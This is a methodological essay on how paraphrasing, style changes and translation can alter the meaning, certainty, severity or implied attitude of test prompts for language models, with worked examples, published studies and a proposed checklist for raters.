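The instructions given to a rewording model can lead it to change the meaning. Chataigner and colleagues gave the models "Chris is slim" and "Chris is skinny" as an example of a correct swap, though "skinny" is less flattering. They also asked for up to five versions, and both models nearly always produced all five when swapping in synonyms. Asking for that many may have encouraged strained choices such as DeepSeek's "novel lodger" for "new roommate".

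Prepositions caused few changes of meaning, but changing one can still matter. "Results for the competition" is a fair rewording of "results of the competition". But when DeepSeek changed "an engineering candidate for a software company" to a candidate "from a software company", the new wording implied that the applicant might already work there. Similarly, if a nurse "looked into" a colleague's medical record, changing "into" to "at" would turn an investigation into what may have been only a glance.

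### Active and passive

Turning "Pat loves Chris" into "Chris is loved by Pat" keeps the facts and changes only the emphasis. In one of AUGMENT's passages, two people came into a lawyer's office, one of them in a wheelchair. The passive version reads "the lawyer's office was entered by two people". When asked who was unable to understand the discussion, Gemma 3 12B correctly answered "can't answer" for the original but chose the man in the wheelchair for the passive version. The new sentence is clumsy but describes the same event, so the wrong answer looks like a real fault in the model.

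Longer sentences give a model more chances to make mistakes. One passage describes a slow day at a crisis center, with only two people coming in. GPT-4o reworded this to say that only two people came in, "making it a slow day". Annotators rejected the rewording for changing the meaning, presumably because it presents the low number of visitors as the cause of the slow day rather than a detail about it. The rewording also fails to use the passive voice.

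Putting a sentence in the passive can also change who a word refers to. In "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking", the colleague is the nurse's. If the sentence becomes "A colleague's medical record was looked at by a nurse without asking", the colleague could be the speaker's, which might give the speaker a personal stake in the answer.

### Formal style and dialect

Formal rewording had the highest share of valid paraphrases. "I have received your email" is a good formal version of "I got your email". But GPT-4o also changed "discussing their recent health challenges" to "deliberating over" them, which suggests that the people had a decision to make.

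A formal rewrite can also describe one person more respectfully than another. One BBQ passage mentions "a really obese guy and a slim one", and the question asks who frequently plays sports. The formal version has "a particularly obese gentleman and a slim individual". Gemma 3 12B chose "the slim guy" for the original and correctly said "not answerable" for the formal version. The rewrite uses a courteous word only for the obese man, and it no longer says that the slim person is a man, although one of the answer options is still "the slim guy". These differences could matter in a test of stereotypes about body shape, but the formal style itself may also have made the model more careful.

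"They walking too fast" is a correct AAE version of "They are walking too fast". The verb "be" is more difficult. The instructions to the models include the rule that AAE uses it for habitual or recurring actions, but they also include "I be at the office" as a version of "I am at the office". The AAE sentence means that the speaker is regularly there, while the standard sentence can mean that the speaker is there now. This rewording would therefore change the meaning of a prompt that asks where someone is at this moment.

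None of AUGMENT's annotators had formal expertise in AAE, although they received descriptions of its features. They found almost no changes of meaning in this set, but people who don't know a dialect well could easily miss such changes, so fluent AAE speakers should check these prompts.

### Shortening and expansion

Shortening is safe if it removes only surplus words, as when "an average duration of smoking" becomes "an average smoking duration". It is riskier when the text contains words such as "may" and "possibly", which can look like surplus. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. When the model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it gave lung disease as the explanation.

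Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. For radiology sentences, the range was 24% to 38%. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. These figures include slight differences and are based on ratings by another model, GPT-5.4-mini. On 240 pairs that 129 people also rated, GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, though the people agreed only weakly with one another.

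Shortening a question may also make it easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 reworded test questions. In 13 of them, the numbers differed from the original, always in a way that the paper counts as equivalent, such as "10 years" for "a decade". One of the 13 replaced "triple digits" with "above 99", which also allows 1,000. The audit also points to a question in which someone has five pen pals and stops writing to two, which the reworded version gives as "the remaining 3". The number is correct, but the model no longer has to do the subtraction.

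Expansion can be equally harmless, as when "within 30 minutes" becomes "within the span of 30 minutes", but a single added word can alter a claim. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, rewrote claims from scientific papers and asked 11 models whether a table or figure supported them. In one cautious rewrite, "13% were smokers" became "roughly 13% identified as smokers", which changes a claim about behavior into one about how people describe themselves.

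Four researchers judged 282 of the rewrites and found 81.8% consistent with the original. They found 90% consistent when the model had inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and 74.5% when it had polished the claim to impress reviewers.

The cautious rewrites made all 11 models roughly 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to call a claim supported, whether or not the evidence supported it. Wu and colleagues present this as sensitivity to style. Some of the increase may be good reasoning, since "approximately 46.6%" is true in more circumstances than "46.6%" and is therefore easier to support.

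### Rewriting a rewrite

Small changes can add up when a model rewords its own output. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated texts back and forth up to 100 times. In the original version of one article, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, one slab had fallen, and the car was damaged and worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus was fined, and after 50 it was receiving compensation.

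Rewording text within English can make it less accurate, even without the errors that translation adds. Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, and factual accuracy fell steadily even though the models were told to keep the full meaning. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so current ones would probably do better.

Still, newer models show a similar effect on certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An independent 20% risk in each round would have affected 67% after five, so the changes accumulated more slowly than that. In scientific findings, by contrast, most of the change occurred in the first round.

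Whether the loss matters depends on how the text is used. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes hospital notes put through five rounds of rephrasing. Software trained on the rephrased notes still predicted readmission about as well as before, but became progressively worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

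Making the rewording less random does not reliably preserve meaning. Mohamed and colleagues found that with almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word distorted certainty more. A tester might therefore get a stable paraphrase that is consistently too confident.

Raters who compare each rewording only with the previous one can miss the total change. A rater might accept "looked into" for "looked at", then "dug into" for "looked into", then "snooped in" for "dug into", even though "snooped in" clearly differs from "looked at". Making every variant directly from the source prompt and comparing it with that prompt is safer.

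### What automatic screening lets through

To pass the automatic filters of Chataigner and colleagues, a paraphrase had to be close enough to the original by a similarity score, not much less predictable to a language model (a rough test of naturalness), and of the requested type. The filters helped much more with some kinds of rewording than others:

| Rewording | Valid before screening (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) | Valid among those that passed |
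|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82%, 65% | 89% |
| Synonyms | 77%, 62% | 67% |
| Active/passive | 33%, 39% | 43% |
| Formal style | 92%, 89% | 93% |
| AAE | 72%, 76% | 83% |

Nearly all of the formal-style paraphrases were valid before filtering, so the 93% is weak evidence that the filters work. For synonyms, they barely helped. The filters may do worse on new text, since the researchers tuned them on these same human judgments.

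The similarity score is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. AUGMENT used a cutoff of 0.75, and "The family for young kids needed a new roommate" passed as a version of "The family with young kids needed a new roommate". A formal rewrite of a passage about a job interview failed, although annotators had accepted it.

Some studies use embeddings instead of human raters to check whether rewording preserves meaning. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) edited moral dilemmas to make them more neutral, then added details to see whether models changed their choices. The neutral versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.27 for randomly matched dilemmas. They conclude that the editing preserved the meaning, apart from deliberate changes to personal relationships.

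The comparison with random pairs shows only that each edited dilemma was still about roughly the same situation, not that it kept its meaning. Two versions of a dilemma about killing a gang leader to save hostages will resemble each other far more than either resembles a dilemma about cheating in an exam, even if one version says the killing would save the hostages and the other says it would not.

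Changing one word can have little effect on the score because the rest of the text stays the same. The neutral dilemmas average about 36 words. If an embedding were just the average of 36 unrelated word vectors of equal length, replacing one word would leave 35 unchanged and give a cosine similarity of 35/36, or about 0.97, whether the new word were a synonym or an opposite. Real embeddings also depend on context, but opposites such as "allowed" and "forbidden" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often similar.

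Sauter and Schirmer's results show that changing a few words can affect people's moral choices. In one dilemma, they replaced "a group of hostages" with "your family" and left nearly everything else alone. In a survey of 132 people, changes of this kind made respondents about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule. Their main results compare the neutral dilemmas with the versions containing added details, so they don't depend on the neutral dilemmas matching the originals. The results of an invariance test that used the same check would depend on the reworded prompts matching the originals.

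Embeddings are more useful for spotting broad trends. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays revised by a model moved further from the first draft than essays revised by people, even when the model was told to make minimal edits. This is a good reason to distrust that instruction, although the distance may reflect changes in style as well as meaning.

### Variants chosen because they changed an answer

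Some researchers generate many rewordings and keep those that make a model change its answer. This finds faults in the model efficiently, but it also collects rewordings that changed the prompt's meaning, because a change in meaning is a good reason to change an answer.

Let *d* be the share of variants that are defective, *a* the chance that a defective variant changes the answer, and *b* the chance that a sound one does. Among the variants that changed the answer, the defective share is

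*da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*)

Suppose 5% of variants are defective, and a model changes its answer on half of those and on 5% of the sound ones. Then about 34% of the variants that change the answer are defective. If a better model changes its answer on only 1% of the sound variants but still on half of the defective ones, that share rises to about 72%. So as models become less sensitive to wording, more of their apparent failures will be due to the tester's defective variants.

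The problem can be severe. For an early benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 methods of fooling language software to standard tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions are duplicates. They discarded more than 85% of the output from most of the automatic methods they screened.

Much of the screening behind that figure was automatic, so it doesn't measure how often meaning drifted either. For the five methods that altered individual words, the first step removed examples that had fooled one model but not two others, and the second removed those with too many changed words. Together these steps removed 77% to 85% of the examples, depending on the task. Five crowd workers then labeled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four chose its original label. This removed 53% to 71% of the examples they labeled.

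The first step may have made the raters' job harder. A rewording that changes the right answer should make every model appear wrong, whereas one that exploits a quirk of a single model will often fail on others. By comparison, raters found most of Wu and colleagues' rewrites consistent, and nobody had selected those for their effect on a model. The comparison is rough, because Wu and colleagues used a language model, while the older methods mostly swapped words mechanically. Morris and colleagues had seen the same weakness in two word-swapping programs.

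Some defects remained even with five raters per example. Wang and colleagues print an example from the finished benchmark in which the two original questions ask whether someone can learn mixed martial arts at 26 and at 24. The program changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both now ask about the same age. The benchmark still labels them as not equivalent, so a model that labels them equivalent is marked wrong. In another example, the program changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life", and the model was marked wrong for judging that the question no longer matched one about influence.

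The simplest precaution is to have people approve the variants before anyone runs the model. If a tester can check only some variants afterward, the sample should include variants that left the model's answer unchanged as well as those that changed it, because both groups can contain defective pairs.

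## Changes of intent, severity and implication

Approving variants before the model runs helps only if raters notice what has changed. A wrong number or a missing name is fairly easy to spot, but raters can more easily miss a change in what the prompt asks for, how bad an act sounds or what the writer seems to think of it, because both versions may state the same facts.

### Beyond the stated facts

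A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as asking, ordering, promising or complaining. The same sentence can perform different speech acts. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a stern father says it to his daughter while she plays a game, and an expression of regret when a teaching assistant says it after posting the wrong assignment. For *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) had a language model write scenarios like these, then asked people what each question implied. People agreed with the intended reading nearly 90% of the time for insults and rhetorical remarks, but less often for offers and requests.

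Rewording "Was that wrong?" as "What should the nurse do now?" turns a request for a verdict into a request for advice.

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. In *Meaning and framing* (2020), the philosopher Sarah Fisher gives the example "Federico regrets missing the shot", which takes for granted that Federico missed. She points out that the presupposition remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, so "Federico doesn't regret missing the shot" still implies a miss. Likewise, "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record again" presupposes that the nurse had looked at it before.

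An implicature is less closely tied to the words. In an example Fisher takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". The reviewer never says that the singing was bad, but readers will conclude that it was. In the nurse example, "without asking" suggests that the nurse should have asked.

Connotation is the set of attitudes and associations that a word carries beyond what it refers to. "Belly button", "navel" and "umbilicus" all name the same part of the body, but people tend to use "belly button" with children and "umbilicus" with doctors. Severity is how grave an act, harm or request sounds. Connotation often affects severity, and so can a word that seems redundant. Medical records are confidential anyway, yet "looked at a colleague's confidential medical record" sounds worse than the same sentence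 without "confidential".

### Six versions of the nurse question

Each variant below makes one change to "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking. Was that wrong?"

| New wording | What it alters |
|---|---|
| "A nurse snooped in a colleague's medical record…" | Connotation and severity. It also suggests a motive, curiosity. |
| "Was that acceptable?" | The request. "Yes" now expresses approval, and the standard may be different. |
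| "A nurse only looked at a colleague's medical record…" | Implicature and severity. The nurse apparently didn't copy or share anything, and the writer seems to think it a small matter. |
| "I'm a nurse, and I looked at a colleague's medical record…" | The speech act and the narrator. The text is now partly a confession, from someone with a stake in the answer. |
| "How wrong was that?" | Presupposition. The question takes for granted that the act was wrong and asks only about the degree. |
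| "A nurse apparently looked at a colleague's medical record…" | Certainty. The writer no longer vouches for what happened. |

A rater who checks only that each version still mentions a nurse, a colleague and a medical record would pass all six, even though each could reasonably change the answer. "Only" encourages leniency and "snooped" encourages blame, so a test that used both might find no average effect of wording even if the model reacted strongly to each.

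When "Was that wrong?" is reworded as "Was that acceptable?", a tester can't always just reverse the expected answer. Someone who thinks a nurse was careless but not culpable might say that the act was neither wrong nor acceptable. A tester who expects opposite answers would record the two "no" answers as a contradiction.

### Logical and information equivalence

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar problem in experiments on people. In a framing effect, people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. For example, they rate a treatment more highly after reading that 85% of patients survive for five years than after reading that 15% die within five years. The two descriptions are truth-conditionally equivalent, meaning that one is true exactly when the other is. Psychologists usually call this logical equivalence.

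Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions also have information equivalence, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

The standard demonstration uses a glass of water. In a 2003 experiment by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, participants imagined that Mary left a glass on the table and came back to find its contents changed. Mary then described the glass, and participants said whether it had more likely been full or empty before. Fisher gives the results for six descriptions:

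| Water in the glass now | Mary's "full" wording | Thought it had been full | Mary's "empty" wording | Thought it had been full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | "a quarter full" | 35% | "three-quarters empty" | 94% |
| One half | "half full" | 50% | "half empty" | 80% |
| Three quarters | "three-quarters full" | 56% | "a quarter empty" | 79% |

Both wordings in each row describe the same amount of water, but "empty" led more people to conclude that the level had fallen. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant.

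This inference makes sense only if speakers do choose their words this way. *Framing effects and rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some sides of the die were black and the others were white. When each color came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of blacks if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would have expected.

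Probability theory shows what a listener can learn from this. Let C be some background fact, and suppose that a speaker is more likely to choose wording A over wording B when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows that C is more probable after hearing A than after hearing B:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose a listener knows that three of the six rolls came up black, and thinks black is equally likely to be the rare color or the common one. If the speaker reports "three blacks", the probability that black is rare rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker reports "three whites", it falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The reports are logically equivalent, but the speaker's choice between them is good evidence about which color is rare.

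Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of something. Sher and McKenzie had people read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team and describe its record to a manager. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were much more likely to describe the team in terms of its successes if it was the brilliant one.

Listeners may use this information without noticing. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants started with a full glass and an empty one, and were asked to pour water between them and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants asked for a half-empty cup chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for a half-full one. Their answers to a questionnaire afterward showed that they hadn't realized the experiment was about wording. Raters may therefore respond differently to two prompts even if they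 report no difference between them, which is one reason to also compare people's answers to the two versions.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers have known since Donald Rugg's work in 1941 that people do not treat "forbid" and "allow" as opposites. According to Bregje Holleman's book *The forbid/allow asymmetry*, about 50% of respondents may say yes when asked whether the authorities should forbid something, but up to 75% may say no when asked whether the authorities should allow it. The two percentages should match if not allowing something is the same as forbidding it.

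Using "forbid" or "allow" in a question does not seem to change people's opinions. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, ran two experiments, one about environmental issues and one about ethnic groups, and found that questions with either verb measure the same attitude. People express that attitude differently when they have to choose an answer.

The leading explanation is that people with moderate views find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme, so they answer no to both questions. For example, suppose 50% of people firmly oppose something, 25% firmly support it, and 25% say no to both questions. Then 50% will say yes to forbidding it and 75% will say no to allowing it, as in the figures above.

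In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman reported ten further experiments, which showed that this is only part of the explanation. People also have a less definite idea of what the answers mean for "allow" questions than for "forbid" questions. For instance, "yes, allow" might express anything from grudging tolerance to support. "Allow" questions therefore measure people's attitudes less uniformly.

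The same problem could arise with a language model. Suppose it answers no to both "Should hospitals forbid nurses to open colleagues' records?" and "Should hospitals allow nurses to open colleagues' records?" Both answers could reflect one moderate position, such as that nurses may open the records for some purposes, but a tester might report that the model's position reversed with the verb. Letting the model answer "in some cases" would help testers tell a moderate position from a reversal.

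### Bias or information?

If a model condemns a nurse who "snooped" but not one who "looked", it may be showing a bias or responding sensibly to the different meanings of the two words.

The argument for calling it a bias depends on description invariance, the principle that redescribing something should not change a judgment about it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman regarded this as a basic requirement of rationality. The principle also has practical appeal, since two nurses who did the same thing should not get different verdicts because one has a more hostile accuser. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar concern about models whose moral verdicts vary with how skillfully people present their side.

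The opposing view is that "snooped" is evidence a model shouldn't ignore. People who write "snooped" usually believe the nurse was being nosy, and they may know things the prompt leaves out. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that sensitivity to implied meaning can explain several classic framing effects in people.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, apply this defense to a reaction to wording only if some background fact leads speakers to choose that wording and the same fact justifies the listener's reaction. They accept that nobody has shown this for the most famous framing effect, which concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. People are more willing to gamble on an uncertain treatment program if the alternative is described as "400 people will die" than if it is described as "200 people will be saved". It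 isn't clear what fact could lead a speaker to choose the first description and also give the listener a reason to gamble.

In invariance tests, a paraphrasing program usually chooses the wording. Its only information about the nurse comes from the source prompt, so its choice of "snooped" is not evidence that she was nosy. The model under test can't detect from the prompt alone that a program chose the word. Its reaction to the word may therefore be wrong in the test and still be right for most prompts that people write.

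*On glasses half full or half empty* suggests approaching the dispute by settling how to interpret a description before asking whether the response to it is rational. How to interpret a description in a prompt depends partly on the model's job. If a hospital uses a model to screen complaints, the model should probably discount the complainant's choice of verb and focus on what the nurse did. If a friend of the nurse wants advice, the verb may be a useful clue. Researchers should decide which of these uses they are testing before they see any results.

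McKenzie and colleagues offer another defense that does not depend on hidden information. Sometimes a person's values do not settle which option is better. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. If neither choice is a mistake, it is also not a mistake to choose differently when the options are described differently.

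Verdicts may change most where the dilemma leaves most room for doubt, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit this idea fairly well. Editing the dilemma changed 54% of verdicts when models had first decided that nobody was at fault, but 8.9% when they had first blamed the other party. Still, an advice service that gives opposite answers to two people in the same position treats them unequally, even if each answer is defensible.

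Ordinary people also disagree about whether equivalent descriptions should get the same rating. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some ground beef was, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. Only 15% of all participants changed an answer when they saw the descriptions side by side. Participants then judged, on an 11-point scale, how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently. The average was 6.4 among people whose own ratings had differed and 3.3 among the others. After hearing arguments from both sides, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

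Raters will probably split in the same way if nobody tells them whether implied information counts. Some would pass "85% lean" and "15% fat" as equivalent and others would reject the pair, even if they all rated carefully.

### Does the implied information belong to the meaning?

In philosophy, this becomes the question of where a sentence's meaning ends and the inferences people draw from its use begin. Fisher discusses a basketball player who "made 60% of his shots" or, equivalently, "missed 40%". The second description suggests that the player missed a lot, and the question is whether that suggestion is part of the sentence's meaning.

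The suggestion that 40% is a high proportion does not seem to be part of the standing meaning of "The player missed 40% of their shots", which is the meaning the rules of the language give the sentence on every occasion. A speaker can add that 40% is a low proportion without self-contradiction, but cannot add that the player made 70% of the shots.

Speakers may sometimes communicate the suggestion directly. If someone asks why the coach benched Federico, the reply "He missed 40% of his shots" makes sense only if 40% is a lot. Fisher allows for such cases but thinks the suggestion is usually more indirect. The suggestion may instead work by convention, as "hurray" and "alas" signal opposite attitudes to the same news. Fisher accepts that one could call this a kind of meaning but doubts that the label would explain anything new.

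Fisher therefore favors a narrow notion of meaning that excludes the suggestion. Framing is puzzling because two descriptions are equivalent in one respect but have different effects, and a broad notion of meaning would blur the distinction needed to explain this. Fisher does not claim to refute the broader views, which may be more useful for other purposes.

On a narrow view of meaning, a rater can truthfully say that "half full" and "half empty" mean the same thing, but the pair can still be unfit for a test. Settling the philosophical question of what to call the difference between them doesn't settle whether a test must control for it.

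Raters can still use Fisher's test for standing meaning by adding a clause that takes the suggestion back. "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking, as nurses there are entitled to" makes sense, so "without asking" only hints at wrongdoing. "A nurse snooped in a colleague's medical record, as the job required" is close to a contradiction, so "snooped" probably changes what the sentence literally claims. Even a rater with a narrow idea of meaning should object to that change.

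### What "core conflict preserved" leaves open

The human check in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* shows how much can pass under a broad question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had their two reviewers answer five yes-or-no questions about each of the 100 altered dilemmas:

- Did the core moral conflict survive?
- Did the edit change the feature it was supposed to change?
- Did it make any unintended changes?
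- Did the text still make sense?
- Did the dilemma pass overall?

Both reviewers said that the core conflict had survived in all 100. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that 94% passed every check.

The answers to the separate questions are less reassuring. One reviewer reported unintended changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in eight. They gave the same answer for 75 of the 100 dilemmas, so only one dilemma was reported by both reviewers, and 26 were reported by at least one. The 94% matches the answers to the overall question, where both reviewers said yes to 94 dilemmas. The other six may all be among the 26, so at least 20 dilemmas passed overall although a reviewer had reported an unintended change.

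Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, involving shifts in tone, awkwardly placed sentences or details that didn't fit. Many probably were, but a shift in tone can matter a great deal when the question is who deserves the blame.

Six of the 11 kinds of edit added or replaced a sentence to sway the verdict on who was to blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "They've done this kind of thing before". The second example is a new allegation about the other person's past, but the core conflict can stay the same because the same people are still arguing about the same thing. The check would therefore also pass a blame cue added by accident.

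Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate these six edits from the ones that should not change a verdict, and say that a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to new evidence. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Having the narrator claim to have done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points.

In one dilemma, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine. The edit replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two versions factually identical, and the events are the same. But the man now denies doing wrong instead of asking whether he did, and a reader might reasonably think worse of someone who shows no doubt.

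One edit treated as surface noise removed the opening sentence of a post about body image, and at least three models changed their verdicts. The sentence gave the narrator's height, age and weight, which may well have been relevant.

Another problem with the point-of-view results is that the instructions to the models changed along with the narrator, which reviewers could not have found by reading the dilemmas. For the original posts, models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For first-person rewrites, they judged whether the author was "in the wrong", which is arguably a different standard. These rewrites changed 21.3% of verdicts. Just asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas, so the new instructions could account for part of the effect. Raters need to see everything the model sees, including the instructions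 and the answer options.

### A checklist by dimension

Raters are less likely to miss a change when they answer a separate question about each kind than when they only judge whether the overall meaning is the same. The questions below could replace questions 2 to 4 of the general rating form. Raters answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and for each "yes" they copy the words that led to it.

| Dimension | Question | Wording that should get a yes |
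|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does either text state or rule out something that the other leaves open? | "without permission" for "without asking" |
| Request | Do the texts ask for different things, or would "yes" mean something different? | "Was that acceptable?" |
| Severity | Does the act or harm sound worse in one text? | "snooped in" |
| Blame cues | Does only one text give a particular reason to blame or excuse someone? | "looked at … again" |
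| Implied attitude | Does the writer seem more approving, more critical or more personally involved in one text? | "I'm a nurse, and I looked at…" |
| Certainty | Does the writer seem surer of what happened in one text? | "apparently looked at" |

A single rewording can change several dimensions at once. Raters should mark "snooped in" as a change in severity, blame cues and implied attitude, and probably in facts, so a researcher who uses it to study severity changes the other dimensions too.

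Before the rating starts, the researcher should decide which answers will disqualify a pair. A test of arithmetic may need only the first two dimensions to stay the same, while a test of moral verdicts probably needs all six. If the aim is to see how a model handles hostile wording, the researcher wants a yes for severity, but a yes for request is still a defect.

Asking six questions takes longer than asking one, but not six times as long, because the rater reads each pair of texts only once. Suppose reading a pair takes 20 seconds and each answer takes five. One question then takes 25 seconds per pair, and six take 50. For 500 pairs with three raters each, the total rises from about 10 hours to about 21.

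False alarms may be the larger problem. If a rater wrongly answers yes to each question for 3% of good pairs, and these errors are independent, a rater who answers six questions will reject about 17% of the good pairs. Rechecking the flagged pairs would save many of the good ones. Raters may also start to invent differences if they are repeatedly asked to look for them.

The Fragility audit gives some evidence that the specific questions are worth asking. Reviewers objected to 26 dilemmas when asked about unintended changes but only six when asked for an overall verdict, counting every dilemma to which at least one reviewer objected. The audit doesn't show how many of the objections to the 26 dilemmas were justified, and some of the difference must come from reviewers sensibly deciding that a change was too small to matter. But that decision depends on the purpose of the test, and a researcher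 who receives only an overall yes can't review it.

The overall question is still worth asking at the end, since raters may notice a problem that fits none of the six dimensions. A researcher short of money could ask all the questions in a pilot and then drop any that never revealed a real difference. This is risky with a small pilot, because if raters find no change of request in 30 pairs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

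## Checking translations: bilingual reviewers and back-translation

A rater who reads only English can't use the checklist on a Spanish translation. Researchers therefore ask bilingual people to compare the two texts, or they use back-translation, which turns the Spanish back into English so that English readers can compare it with the original.

Translation also forces changes of meaning that are easy to avoid when rewording a text in the same language. "A nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's sex, but a Spanish translator normally has to choose between *enfermera*, a woman, and *enfermero*, a man. The translator also has to choose between a familiar and a formal word for "you". Researchers have to decide which of these choices matter for the test.

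### Reviewing a translation directly

Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, describe one of the larger recent checks. They translated 805 tasks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers, from English into 11 languages. Google Translate wrote a first draft, and a language model checked and improved it. Native speakers who were also fluent in English then reviewed about a quarter of the translations. For each one, the reviewer followed these steps:

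1. Read the English text.
2. Read the translation.
3. Rate from 1 to 5 how well the translation preserves the meaning (its "adequacy").
4. Rate from 1 to 5 how natural it sounds, and do the same for how well formulas, variable names and other formatting survived.
5. Say whether the task is still answerable, or whether a major mistake, such as a reversed meaning, has made the original question impossible to answer.
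6. Add notes if necessary, but don't correct the translation.

The researchers also planted translations with deliberate errors and report that reviewers reliably caught them. They don't say how subtle the errors were.

The main text gives a mean adequacy of 4.43 for 2,200 translations. The appendix gives 4.47 for "over 2,000", from a table that leaves out Chinese, which may explain the difference. Russian had the highest mean, 4.80, and Arabic the lowest, 3.86. Arabic's low score may be due to worse translations or stricter reviewers.

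The languages ranked differently on answerability. Reviewers judged 94% of the Arabic tasks answerable but only 88% of the Japanese ones, even though Japanese had a mean adequacy of 4.36. Answerability was mildly related to whether an agent succeeded at the translated task, while the other ratings were at most very weakly related to it.

A moral question needs a stricter standard than whether people can answer it, because they could still answer a question that had changed from "Was that wrong?" to "Was that acceptable?"

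Hofman and colleagues name the variety of each language, such as Brazilian Portuguese or Latin American Spanish. This helps in choosing reviewers, because someone from Madrid may object to wording that is normal in Mexico City. They also released a subset of about 190 translations per language that had passed review. For an invariance test, this subset is more useful than a high average score because it excludes the rejected translations.

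The order of reading could matter too. A reviewer who has just read the English knows what the translation is supposed to mean, and may not notice that it is unclear on its own. A researcher could show the translation first and ask the reviewer to write down the information and the request it contains. The reviewer would then read the English and look for differences.

### The XSTS scale

In 2022, Licht, Gao and colleagues, in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, introduced a scale called XSTS, which adapts the Semantic Textual Similarity scale for comparing sentences in different languages. The reviewer sees a sentence and its translation, without being told which is which, and rates how closely their meanings match. The instructions illustrate each score with pairs of English sentences:

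| Score | Relation between the two sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exactly equivalent in meaning, style, emphasis and implication | "What's up yu'all?" / "Howdy guys!" |
| 4 | Nearly equivalent, with minor differences in style, emphasis or possible implication | "for more info call" / "for more information call now" |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ | "a rainy Tuesday morning" / "a Tuesday morning" |
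| 2 | Some details match, but important information differs or is missing | "James voted for Biden" / "Biden voted for James" |
| 1 | Less than half of the core ideas match | "The woman is playing the violin" / "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |

XSTS scores don't correspond directly to scores on the original scale. For example, a pair that differs only in unimportant details gets a 4 on the original scale and a 3 on XSTS.

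XSTS puts meaning before fluency for three reasons. Many of the languages that Licht and colleagues work with have little text for training translation software, so the software often loses the meaning altogether. They also argue that judgments of fluency are more subjective and therefore vary more between reviewers. Finally, much of their material came from social media, where the original may be ungrammatical. Under their rules, "One two three apples oranges green" gets a 5 if the other sentence is equally garbled.

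Professional translators rated translations between English and six other languages, using either XSTS or an ordinary five-point quality scale. Their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.55 with XSTS and 0.43 with the quality scale. Agreement varied widely. For Indonesian, agreement with XSTS was 0.12 for translations into English and 0.99 for translations from English.

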